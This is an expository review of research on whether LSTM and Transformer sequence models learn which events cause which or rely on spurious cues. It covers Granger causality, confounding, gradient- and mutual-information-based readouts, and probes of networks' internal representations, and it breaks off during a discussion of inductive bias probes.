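# Whether deep sequence models learn which events cause which, and how explicit temporal rules could test it

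## What the question asks

Deep sequence models are neural networks that read a list of events in time order and predict something from it, such as the next event or a label for the whole list. Much of the data comes from hospital patient records, machine logs and video. A model can predict well because it has learned which events cause later ones, or because it has found patterns that merely correlate with the outcome. A good score on familiar data cannot distinguish between the two.

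Suppose an annotator watches a short baseball clip and tags it "strike". In the simplest kind of strike, the pitcher throws, the batter swings and the bat misses the ball. A network that sees enough tagged clips might learn this sequence, but the clips also show other events, such as the umpire's signal. Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2018), in *Fine-grained Activity Recognition in Baseball Videos*, cut 4,290 clips from twenty televised games and remarked that detecting a strike often relies on that signal, or its absence, at the end of the pitch. After a swing and a miss, the umpire's raised arm predicts the tag very well, but it didn't make the batter miss. A cue is an event like this, which predicts an outcome without causing it.

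After-effects of this sort can help a network a good deal. Piergiovanni and Ryoo's best model learned which stretches of a clip to weigh most. It reached 62.6 in mean average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking right tags above wrong ones, against 57.7 for a network with a running memory. They found the method especially helpful for strikes, hits and fouls, and attributed this to changes in the picture after the event. For a hit, the learned stretches covered the start of the pitch and also the camera's cut to the runner and the ball. The cut does not cause the hit. Relying on it hardly matters for tagging old footage, but it would matter if the broadcaster changed its camera work, or if a coach wanted to know what leads to hits.

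The accompaniment can also be a background scene instead of an event. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested video networks on clips that show a person doing one thing against the background of another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. A standard classifier named the person's action in 11.7% of the clips and the background's usual action in 26.2%. Patterns like these are spurious regularities, meaning that they predict the outcome in the training data but would stop predicting it if someone changed the events or the scene by hand.

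Samel, Zhao and colleagues (2022) posed the question in its present form in *Learning Temporal Rules from Noisy Time-Series Data*. They wrote that LSTM and Transformer networks gave the best predictions available, but that it was uncertain whether the networks' inner representations "learn the underlying causal sequence of events or overfit spurious signals". They call basic happenings, such as a pitch, a swing or a dose of a drug, atomic events. A composite event is a labelled outcome that several atomic events produce in a certain order. A temporal rule states that order in readable form. For example, the rule for a strike might be "if a pitch comes before a swing and the swing comes before a miss, then strike". The same notation works for baseball, where the link between events is partly set by the rule book, and for a hospital, where the order of drug and symptom matters because of what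 happens in the body.

Samel and colleagues named three benefits of representations that are faithful to the causes. The network would be easier to interpret, cope better with out-of-distribution data (test data from a different distribution than the training data), and adapt to smaller data sets. The second benefit has the clearest reasoning. A swing and a miss make a strike no matter who films the game, though this holds only where the change in data leaves the causes themselves alone. Small data sets should become easier because a known mechanism leaves less to estimate. Interpretability does not follow automatically, since a network could track the right causes in a code that nobody can read. That is one reason Samel and colleagues built a system with explicit rules and compared it with an LSTM.

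### How the networks read a sequence

An event sequence is a list of events of known types in time order, often with time stamps. The survey *Advances in Temporal Point Processes* (Zhou, Kong and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $(t_1, k_1), \ldots, (t_N, k_N)$, where $t_n$ is the time of the n-th event and $k_n$ is its type. A network first turns each event's type and time into a vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts.

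A recurrent network reads these vectors one at a time. It keeps a hidden state $h_n$, a vector that summarises everything so far, and computes each new state from the old one and the latest event: $h_n = \text{Update}(h_{n-1}, y_n)$, where $y_n$ is the vector for event n. Early versions lost track of distant events, because the training signal faded or blew up on its way back through many steps. The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, eases this with a separate memory $c_n$ and a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every event. In the usual form,

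$$c_n = f_n \odot c_{n-1} + i_n \odot \tilde{c}_n, \qquad h_n = o_n \odot \tanh(c_n).$$

The gate $f_n$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, $i_n$ sets how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_n$ to write in, and $o_n$ sets how much of the memory to pass on to the prediction. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With $f_n$ near 1, a pitch can stay in memory through a long pause. Any information the network still has about the pitch when the miss arrives must be in those two vectors.

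A Transformer has access to all the past events and looks back over them using an operation called attention. It computes three vectors from each event's vector, called the query, the key and the value. To process the miss, it multiplies the miss's query with the key of each event so far, which gives one score per event. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, say 0.2 for the pitch, 0.7 for the swing and 0.1 for the miss itself. The output is the weighted average of the values, and further layers repeat the operation on the result. In a model that predicts forward in time, a mask blocks attention to later events. *Modeling Patient Care Trajectories with Transformer Hawkes Processes* (2026), which applies the design to health records, calls this "causal masking", as most of the field does. The name is unfortunate here because it means only that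 no information flows from later events to earlier ones, and a network with a causal mask may have learned nothing about which events cause which.

Neither design predicts better in general. *Flexible Intensities Matter* (2026) replaced a Transformer with a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, in an otherwise identical model. The GRU fitted unseen events better on UK Biobank, a large British health study (average log-likelihood per event of −12.34 against −12.87, where higher is better). The Transformer did clearly better on Amazon data, and the two tied on taxi data. The question about causes therefore applies to both designs.

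Training adjusts the numbers in the network so as to improve a score. Where the task is to predict the next event, the usual score is the likelihood of the recorded sequence. Many models output a rate $\lambda^*(t, k)$, the expected number of events of type k per unit of time at time t given the history, and training then maximises

$$\sum_{n} \log \lambda^*(t_n, k_n) - \int_0^T \lambda^*(t)\,dt,$$

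where $\lambda^*(t)$ is the rate for all types together and T the length of the record. The sum grows when the predicted rate was high at the moments when events occurred, and the integral charges for high rates everywhere else. Where the task is to predict an outcome for the whole sequence, such as "strike", training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for a clip that carries the tag is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one of 0.5 costs 0.69.

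A network that tags whole clips can use later cues, such as the umpire's arm and the camera cut, while one that predicts the next event can use only what came before. Neither task's formula has a term for causes, and both early and late events can mislead.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a Transformer called Delphi-2M on the health records of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants to predict the next diagnosis and its timing. In that database, 93% of septicaemia diagnoses come from hospitals, and hospital records are not available for every participant and period. The septicaemia rate Delphi-2M predicts is eight times as high for people with any other hospital data as for people with none. Part of this difference may be medical, since ill people go to hospital, but part appears to come from which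 records reached the database. Adding a missing hospital record would make a past septicaemia more likely to appear in the data without making anyone ill. Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading the model's dependencies as causal.

### Prediction and causation

The best-known attempt to get from prediction to causation is a definition by the economist Clive Granger. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that a series Y causes a series X if

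$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error of the best possible prediction, U is all the information in the universe up to the moment before, and U − Y is the same without Y. In words: Y causes X if leaving out the past of Y makes X harder to predict. Since nobody has the universe on file, the working version, now called Granger causality, replaces U with whatever series the researcher happens to have. *CAUSE* (2020) carries the idea over to event sequences, and extracts from a trained network which types of event help to predict which others.

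Granger recognized that replacing U could mislead. He wrote that "spurious causality" may appear between X and Y if a third series drives both and the researcher has left it out. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) gives a minimal example in which an unrecorded z causes x two steps later and y four steps later. Similarly, an infection might cause a fever on day 2 and a rash on day 4, but if the records list only fevers and rashes, the infection is a hidden common cause. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have the infection, that all ten get the fever and eight get the rash, and that the other 90 get neither. A patient with a fever then has an 80% chance of a rash two days later, and a patient without one has no chance. Fever therefore Granger-causes rash, and a network's output to that effect is statistically correct,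 even though the infection causes both.

If a doctor gives all hundred patients a drug that prevents fever and has no other effect, eight of them still get the rash. Eight would also get it if the doctor instead induced a fever in everyone, so fever has no effect on rash in this ward. Each of these actions is an intervention, meaning that someone sets an event from outside and so cuts its link to whatever normally produces it. The ward's causal event structure consists of facts about which earlier events would change a later one if someone altered them.

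Time order gives only limited protection against mistaking a hidden common cause for a one-way link. According to *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022), this mistake can arise only if the hidden cause takes longer to affect the predicted event than the predictor. The infection does, as do many illnesses with early and late symptoms. Recording the infection helps, because the fever then adds nothing to the forecast. But Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, a memoir of their colleague, note that adding further variables can reverse a finding that one variable Granger-causes another, or a finding that it does not.

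Changing a network's input is also easy to confuse with changing the world. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) defines Granger non-causality as a property of a prediction function: series j is non-causal for series i if the function for i returns the same value whatever history of j it is given. An experimenter can run that check on a trained network in seconds, by deleting the fever from a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk of a rash falls. If it falls, the network uses the fever in its prediction. Only the drug trial gives direct evidence about whether the fever affects the skin.

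### Three meanings of "faithful"

Much of the argument about these networks turns on the word "faithful", which writers use for three quite separate things.

Samel and colleagues use "faithful to causal mechanisms" to mean that a network's internal state tracks the causal structure of real events. For example, the state after a pitch, a swing and a miss, in that order, should differ from the state after any other order in the same way as the real outcomes differ.

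An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, whether or not the network represents the world correctly. Suppose a network tags strikes by the umpire's arm, and an analyst correctly reports this. Her explanation is faithful even though the network doesn't represent what causes a strike. An analyst can also unfaithfully describe a network that tracks the right causes.

Causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers causes from data, often uses the faithfulness assumption, which says that every causal link leaves a statistical trace. The assumption does not depend on using a neural network. The standard worry is that effects can cancel out. A drug might raise blood pressure directly and lower it by the same amount by slowing the heartbeat, so that the drug and blood pressure look unrelated in the records. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) rely on this assumption in *Transformer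 Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, and defend it by arguing that exact cancellation has probability zero in linear models with Gaussian noise. That is a fair defense against exact cancellation, but a near-cancellation can be just as hard to detect in a limited data set.

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper calls the Transformer a causal learner, but they also write that raw attention weights are not a faithful causal signal. These claims are compatible because only the title is about what the network represents. Their objection to attention weights is that they poorly explain what drives the network's output, since deep layers mix information from many events. A network can therefore encode the right causes even if its attention weights favor other events.

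### Three views

Researchers who agree on these definitions still disagree about what trained networks learn. The most hopeful view is that accurate prediction recovers the causes. Wang and colleagues defend this view for forecasting Transformers under stated assumptions, and *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a version of it for a simplified two-layer Transformer. Sceptics answer that networks learn whatever helps them predict, whether or not it is a cause, because the training score doesn't distinguish between the two. Others hold that recorded events alone cannot settle the question, because different causal structures can produce the same records. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) accordingly allows real mechanisms to be inferred from Granger causality only when there is no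 hidden common cause.

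## The view that accurate prediction recovers the causes

Suppose an infection causes both a fever and a rash. If a ward's records include the infection, a good forecast of the rash doesn't depend on the fever, and the model doesn't have to be told that fever doesn't cause the rash. The view that accurate prediction recovers the causes generalises from cases like this. It holds that if the records contain everything relevant, the best possible forecast depends only on the true causes, so a network that forecasts almost perfectly should depend on them too.

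### A theorem about forecasts

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this claim for time series, such as a patient's drug dose, heart rate and blood pressure at every hour. They assume that each value comes from an equation

$$X_{i,t} = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(i,t),\, U_t,\, N_{i,t}),$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the value of series i at time t. The parents, $\mathrm{Pa}(i,t)$, are the recorded past values that directly affect it, $U_t$ stands for unrecorded influences, and $N_{i,t}$ is random noise. The causal graph has a link from series j to series i at lag $\ell$ if the value of j from $\ell$ steps earlier is one of the parents.

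The theorem needs four main assumptions:

- A1, conditional exogeneity: given the parents, the unrecorded influences have no remaining statistical connection with the other recorded past values. This permits some hidden factors, but not one like an unrecorded infection, which ties an earlier fever to a later rash.
- A2, no instantaneous effects: every cause acts at least one time step before its effect. With hourly data, a drug that works in ten minutes breaks this assumption.
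- A3, lag-window coverage: the stretch of past that the model reads is long enough to include all the parents.
- A4, the faithfulness assumption: every causal link leaves a statistical trace.

One of the technical conditions that matters in practice is that every combination of past values must be possible within the range of the data. If the same sensor triggers two alarms and they always go off together, no amount of data can separate their effects.

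Under these assumptions, a link from j to i at lag $\ell$ exists exactly when

$$H_{j,i}^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t} \mid X_{<t})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^{2}\right] > 0.$$

The fraction is a gradient that measures how much the log probability of the observed next value would change if one past value were slightly different. Squaring it keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling when $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data.

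The proof has to work in both directions. The first direction concerns a past value that is not a parent, such as the fever in a ward that records infections. The equation computes the rash from its parents, the unrecorded influences and the noise. The noise is independent of the past, and by A1 the unrecorded influences are independent of the fever once the infection is known. The probability of a rash given the whole past therefore equals its probability given the parents alone. The fever doesn't appear in that expression, so the gradient with respect to the fever is zero everywhere, and so is H.

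Now suppose that H is zero for some past value. Since H is an average of squares, the gradient with respect to that value must be zero almost everywhere, so the function doesn't depend on it. The outcome is then statistically independent of the value, given the rest of the past. A4 rules out such independence for a parent, so the value isn't a parent. A2 and A3 are needed because both steps assume that all the parents are among the inputs.

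Suppose, for example, that blood pressure equals twice the dose an hour ago plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and that heart rate has no effect. For this kind of noise, H is the average squared slope of the forecast divided by the noise variance, so H is 4 for the dose and 0 for heart rate.

H covers more than Granger's original criterion, which is based only on errors in the predicted value. For example, H is positive for a drug that makes blood pressure vary more without changing its average. Wang and colleagues lost this advantage in their experiments because they trained to minimize squared error, which requires only predicting the average correctly.

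The theorem's causal content comes from its assumptions. Halbert White and Xun Lu had already shown in 2010 that, under a condition like A1, a series that is not a Granger cause is almost surely not a structural cause either. Wang and colleagues add A4 to remove the exceptions and provide a quantity that one can compute from a trained forecaster. They acknowledge that a Granger-style test that finds the right causes does so because the structural assumptions hold.

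### Reading the graph from a trained forecaster

The theorem gives exact zeros for non-causes, but a trained network gives small numbers instead, so an experimenter needs a readout, a procedure that extracts a graph from the network. Wang and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a forecast and works back through the layers, dividing the forecast among the inputs. In their version, an input's relevance is its value multiplied by a modified gradient. They average the absolute relevance over the data, then keep the highest-scoring past values for each series as its causes.

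To score a graph against the true one, researchers count two things. Precision is the share of proposed links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the readout proposes. F1 combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is high only if both are high.

The basic simulation had ten series, effects with delays of up to five steps, and about three parents per series. On linear data, the Transformer reached an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.32 for a standard Granger test on all series together and 0.05 for random guessing. VAR-LiNGAM, a method built for linear data, did slightly better at 0.98. The Transformer's score stayed high on larger problems, at 0.97 with 100 linear series and 0.98 with delays of up to 50 steps.

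Nonlinear relations were much harder for the Transformer, whose F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.73, depending on the form of the relation. VAR-LiNGAM's F1 fell to between 0.12 and 0.20 on the same data. PCMCI, a method that tests independences one at a time, beat the Transformer in one of the four nonlinear settings, by 0.62 to 0.58.

The Transformer also needed a lot of data when the causal graph changed partway through the record. With two regimes, F1 rose from 0.62 on 50,000 samples to 0.79 on a million. With ten regimes, it rose only from 0.20–0.22 to 0.25–0.30. Wang and colleagues warn that expressive models may rely on spurious correlations when data are scarce relative to the complexity of the structure. This is a serious limit on the view, since the theorem concerns a perfect fit and a hospital may have only a few thousand patients.

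The other limit they report is unrecorded variables. With three, five and ten hidden variables, F1 dropped to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.60, and they conclude that Transformers are prone to learn spurious links in this situation. Their own figures suggest instead that the drop comes from the readout, which proposes a fixed number of links. Recall stayed at 1.00 throughout, so the readout found every real link. The precision and the number of wrong links imply that it proposed about 30 links every time, three for each of the ten series, while the number of real links among the recorded series fell from about 27 to about 13. A readout that must propose three causes per series will include false ones when fewer than three are recorded, however good the network is. DYNOTEARS, a rival method that can assign fewer causes to a series, stayed at 0.93 or above.

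So this experiment can't establish whether the network itself learned spurious links. The risk remains, because A1 excludes hidden common causes like the infection, so the theorem doesn't apply when they are present. To address this, Wang and colleagues propose passing the Transformer's graph to a causal discovery method that allows for hidden variables, which improved accuracy substantially.

In a check they describe in terms of intervention, they also raised each input by one standard deviation and measured how far the forecast moved. The movement closely matched the relevance scores. This is good evidence that the readout faithfully explains the network, but it isn't evidence about the world, since only the network's input changed.

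### From measurements to lists of events

An error code in a machine log is either there or not, so nobody can nudge it slightly and compute a gradient. Math (2026), in *SEQ2CAUSE*, adapts the idea to event sequences by replacing the gradient with conditional mutual information. This is the amount by which knowing about one event reduces the uncertainty about another, given the earlier history:

$$I(T; E \mid \text{past}) = H(T \mid \text{past}) - H(T \mid E, \text{past}).$$

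Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and is unrelated to the H in the theorem. Suppose a car has a 50% chance of battery failure, given its log so far. A voltage warning, which also has a 50% chance of occurring, would raise the chance of failure to 90%, and its absence would lower it to 10%. Observing whether the warning occurs reduces the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so the warning provides 0.368 nats of information about the failure. An event provides zero nats if it adds no information about the failure beyond what is already in the history.

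A network trained to predict the next event already supplies every probability in this formula. The seq2cause method generates many histories with the network, compares the network's predictions with and without the candidate cause, and accepts a link if the average information exceeds a threshold. It requires no further training, but it assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that time order determines the direction of every link, and that every real link carries more than a minimum amount of information.

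An event can predict a later one without directly causing it. For example, if fire produces smoke and smoke sets off an alarm, fire predicts the alarm. The usual remedy is to hold the observed smoke fixed. Seq2cause instead fills the positions between fire and alarm with randomly chosen events, compares the predictions with and without the fire, and averages over several random fillings, of which two to four were generally enough. If the fire still changes the prediction, the method counts a direct link. This step imitates an experiment, but only inside the network's input, and Math notes that it is valid only if nothing relevant is hidden. It also depends on how well the network predicts after random strings of events, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

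The central theoretical result links causal error to prediction error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the excess loss, meaning the amount by which the network's loss exceeds the lowest loss that the randomness of the data allows. A standard inequality turns $\varepsilon$ into a limit on how far any predicted probability can be from the true one, namely $\delta = \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. If two sets of probabilities are close, their entropies are close as well. Mutual information is a difference of two entropies, so its error is at most twice the error of one:

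$$|\hat{I} - I| \le 2\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}\right), \qquad \Phi(\delta) = \delta \ln 2 + (1+\delta)\, h\!\left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right).$$

$\hat{I}$ is the network's estimate from a large number of generated histories, and h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The limit on the error shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The mathematical conclusion is that "every improvement in next-token prediction tightens causal guarantees for free", which is an unqualified statement of the hopeful view.

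The bound guarantees very little at the accuracy networks reach. In the main experiment, where $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 1.14 nats, but a yes-or-no event can carry at most 0.69. Math also derives a sharper bound that counts only the part of the error relevant to the event. In his worked example, an event type that makes up one in a thousand events, this bound is 0.053 nats. But the average uncertainty about whether such an event comes next is at most 0.008 nats, so no cause could exceed the bound. The experiment's threshold for accepting a link was 0.00003 nats, far below both bounds. The theorem therefore establishes that causal error vanishes in the limit of perfect prediction, but the case for real networks depends on the experiments.

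### One kind of network, several graphs

The main experiment used simulated sequences of 64 events drawn from 1,000 types. Each event's probability depended on recent events, partly through a sparse table of pairwise influences and partly through a small neural network that mixed them. Math trained a Transformer with the LLaMA architecture on these sequences, then compared several ways of extracting a graph for a single sequence. F1 and precision are percentages, and the last column gives the combined number of false and missing links.

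| Readout | What it measures | F1 | Precision | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2cause | Mutual information, with random events in between | 91.3 | 89.7 | 28.6 |
| Neural Granger | Difference in predicted probability with and without the event | 69.2 | 71.6 | 100.2 |
| Saliency | Gradient multiplied by input | 67.3 | 51.4 | 160.2 |
| Shapley values | Average contribution of the event across many subsets of events | 60.0 | 55.5 | 148.0 |
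| Attention | Attention weights | about 50 | 35.0 | 321.0 |

Neural Granger used the same trained network as seq2cause, so the 22-point gap between them comes entirely from the readout. Saliency and Shapley values also used a LLaMA network. The attention weights came from BERT, a Transformer that reads a sequence in both directions, so that comparison changes both the readout and the network. A researcher who had tried only Shapley values might have concluded that the network had learned the causes poorly, when a better readout would have recovered most of them. A bad graph or a bad rule is therefore weak evidence that a network failed to learn the right structure.

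The comparison somewhat favours seq2cause. To decide which links were real, Math intervened on events in the simulator and counted a link if the probabilities of a later event shifted by more than a set amount. He measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which seq2cause also uses to compute its mutual information. This definition of a causal link is reasonable and rests on true interventions, but it puts the other readouts at a disadvantage because they measure something else.

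Seq2cause recovered most of the causal structure as long as the network's excess loss stayed below about 0.1. At higher losses, recall fell but precision stayed near 95%, so the errors were mostly missed links rather than false ones. F1 was still about 81 with 8,000 event types.

Errors accumulated when Math combined 50,000 sequences into one graph for the whole population. For each pair of event types, the method adds up how much the first improves the predicted log probability of the second wherever both occur, and includes the link if the total exceeds a fixed threshold. In this plain form, precision was 4.2% and recall was 99.7%, which means that the method linked nearly everything to everything. The network's small errors at each position had added up to totals above the threshold, even for pairs with no causal link. Precision peaked at around 200 sequences and fell sharply beyond about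 1,000.

This was fixed by calculating how much error could have accumulated for each pair and raising that pair's threshold accordingly. Precision rose to 81.5%, recall fell to 54.6%, and F1 came to 65.4. The improvement also exposes a weakness in the claim that accurate prediction is enough to recover the causes, because the same network, with the same prediction loss, produced both a nearly useless graph and a fairly good one.

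### The vehicle logs

Simulated data satisfy the assumptions by design. The closest thing to a field test uses 300,000 vehicle logs, with 29,100 types of error code, 474 types of failure and about 150 events per log. Math used networks that he and his colleagues had already trained on this kind of data to infer which codes caused each failure. Measured against labels from domain experts, the F1 score was 46.1 for single logs and 56.8 for the population graph. A simple method based on how often codes and failures occur together scored 25.8 on the population task. Five established algorithms failed to finish within three days.

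Some of the experts' labels were incomplete, so some links counted as false may be real, and the scores may be too low. The labels are also opinions, and nobody tested them by triggering a fault in a car to see whether the failure followed.

Seq2cause also assumes that events influence outcomes but outcomes never influence events. This holds if the failure comes after the last code in the log. But if a part starts to fail halfway through the log, it may set off later codes. Those codes would predict the failure extremely well without having caused it, and seq2cause would wrongly list them as causes.

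Math tested the method on imperfect simulated records. Precision stayed above 80% when random events replaced 40% of the history, and the method tolerated losing up to a fifth of the time steps. He presents this as robustness to hidden confounding, but random damage is a milder problem because it weakens real links, whereas a hidden common cause creates a strong, consistent association between events that don't affect each other. He also warns that a network trained on unbalanced logs can miss the causes of rare failures, so someone might assume a fault code is harmless only because the fleet seldom logged it.

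### From the predictions to the inside of the network

The theorem of Wang and colleagues is about the function from past values to predicted probabilities. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients and hence the same graph, even if they work differently inside. So the theorem does not address the question Samel and colleagues asked, which was whether a network's inner representation follows the causes.

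Wang's team say that any model will do if it fits the data well enough. In many of their settings, a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, performed about as well as the deep Transformer. They also tested models on three realistic datasets, covering air quality, traffic and medicine, and scored how well each model ranked true links above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A slimmed-down Transformer scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72 respectively, while a plain two-layer network without attention scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87. The theorem establishes that one can read the graph from accurate predictions, but it leaves open whether the hidden state is organised by that graph.

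An engineer who only wants a list of likely causes can take it from the predictions, whether or not the network stores each mechanism separately. Separate storage could matter when the network has to adapt to a small new data set, because it might need to relearn only the mechanism that had changed.

Several other results concern the network's internals or its training. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) analyzes a simplified two-layer Transformer on a task that requires learning which earlier tokens each token depends on. It proves that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, solves the task by storing the graph of these dependencies in the first attention layer. The network's hidden structure then matches the causal structure, though this is shown only for this task and this small network.

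In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) offer an explanation for why training would favour causes over other available cues when the causes are strongly correlated with one another. They analysed a simplified Transformer on data from a minimal causal chain, which also contains effects that could serve as misleading cues. Early in training, the weights along the dominant causal direction grow quickly while the others stay small. Attention then shifts towards the causes and suppresses their descendants, the events further down the chain. Zhang and colleagues call this "correlation crowding-out". They prove that training converges to a predictor that relies almost exclusively on the causes, and illustrate the process on simulated data and on vision and language tasks.

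This result is the most direct reply to the worry that the training score doesn't distinguish causes from cues. The path that training takes can distinguish them even if the score doesn't. But the proof requires what Zhang and colleagues call a dominant-coordinate condition. Where that condition fails, the proof doesn't rule out that the network relies on a cue, such as the camera's cut to the runner after a hit.

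In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) take a more cautious approach and ask whether Transformers learn the statistical properties that causal discovery needs. They first prove that existing algorithms can find a unique causal model for token sequences if the usual assumptions hold and the order in time is known. They then train networks on mixtures of Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, and test for two properties, conditional independence and Markov exchangeability. Markov exchangeability means that two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same token and contain the same transitions equally often. For example, AABA and ABAA are equally probable because both start with A and contain one step each from A to A, A to B and B to A.

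The Transformers learned both properties, but as rankings of which tokens were more probable, not as exact probabilities. This is more encouraging for the general view than for the particular methods above, because the gradient theorem and the mutual information bound both need probabilities close to the true ones, which a correct ranking doesn't ensure.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports on 45 small Transformers trained on sequences containing a common cause and its two effects, in three different contexts. In one context, the networks were never trained to predict the cause after seeing both effects. Their predictions of it there were about ten times further from ideal than their predictions were on average, but still far better than chance. Once a network had seen the cause, one effect no longer changed its prediction of the other, even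 in that context. A forecaster in the ward example should treat fever and rash the same way after learning of the infection. This depends on the infection appearing in the data at least some of the time.

The strongest evidence about inner states comes from Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They listed every four-variable causal model of a certain simple kind. Each model has ten weights, six for possible links and four for constants, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which makes 59,049 models. They then generated text about these models in an invented language and trained a 12-layer Transformer to predict the next token.

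Every model had an arbitrary four-letter code, followed by two kinds of text. Data strings gave noisy values of the four variables, often after an intervention had set one or two of them. Inference strings gave the correct answers to counterfactual questions. For example, given that V1 was −0.8 and V4 was −0.3, what would V2 have been if someone had set V3 to 0.9? To answer, one has to infer the random influences in the observed case, make the change, and recompute the rest.

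For 1,000 of the models, the training data included only data strings. The network still answered counterfactual questions about them with an average error of 0.016 in the predicted mean, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. The error was 0.017 for models whose inference strings were in the training data. Memory can't explain the result, because the training data included no counterfactual answers for those 1,000 models. The network must have worked out each model from the noisy data and applied a method of inference that it had learned on the others.

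Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the causal models inside the network by training linear decoders, simple formulas that predict a causal model's weights from the network's activations. They tested the decoders on causal models not used to train them. At the best layer for each weight, the decoders were right between 50% and 100% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The network's own answers were so accurate that the network probably holds more information about the weights than a linear decoder can extract.

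Finally, they changed the activations so that the decoder output a link of strength 1 where there had been none. In the example they show, the network's answers changed to those correct for a model with that link. So the network was using this representation to produce its answers.

Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict passive observations can't get beyond associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that a network can receive data passively even when the data describe interventions, as ordinary language often does. That is a fair reply for language, but their experiment implies less about event logs, because their training text included the results of interventions on all 59,049 models and worked counterfactual answers for most of them. A hospital record contains nothing equivalent if doctors chose every drug based on the patient's symptoms.

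## The view that networks learn whatever predicts

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network learned causal models from text full of interventions and worked answers to counterfactual questions. Sceptics ask what a network learns without such text. Since training rewards only good predictions, the network can treat two different situations as the same if they require the same prediction.

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions but not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks trained on orbits, walks and board games would go beyond prediction, as Newton did, and learn the underlying mechanisms. They mostly did not, and this result is the best evidence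 for the view that networks learn whatever predicts.

### A test that uses new tasks

Vafa and colleagues look at how a trained network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples, rather than searching its weights for Newton's law, because the insides of large networks are hard to interpret. The network has to guess about cases it hasn't seen, and its guesses show which cases it treats as alike. Its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another is its inductive bias, so they call the test an inductive bias probe.

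The probe needs a hypothesis about what the network might have learned. This takes the form of a set of states and a function $\phi$ that gives the state $\phi(x)$ for each input sequence x. In the board game Othello, x is the list of moves so far and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board. For yes-or-no tasks, the probe works as follows:

1. Give each state the label 0 or 1 at random, and build a small data set of sequences with the labels of their states.
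2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this data set, meaning that its training continues with the labels as the new target.
3. Record what the copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy. Vafa and colleagues used 100 data sets of 100 examples each.

The probe doesn't score accuracy, because a small data set may leave several correct ways to fill in the rest. It measures whether the predictions follow the states. The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, is the share of cases in which two sequences in the same state get the same prediction:

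$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\big(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)\big) \,\middle|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right].$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on data set D, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, is the share of cases in which two sequences in different states get different predictions:

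$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\big(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)\big) \,\middle|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\right].$$

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2, and "right, right" and "right, right, stay" end at position 3. The table lists the predictions that three imaginary networks might make for these four sequences, in that order, under each possible labelling of the two positions.

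| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Network that tracks the position | Network that tracks the last move | Network that tracks the legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| **R-IB** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **D-IB** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

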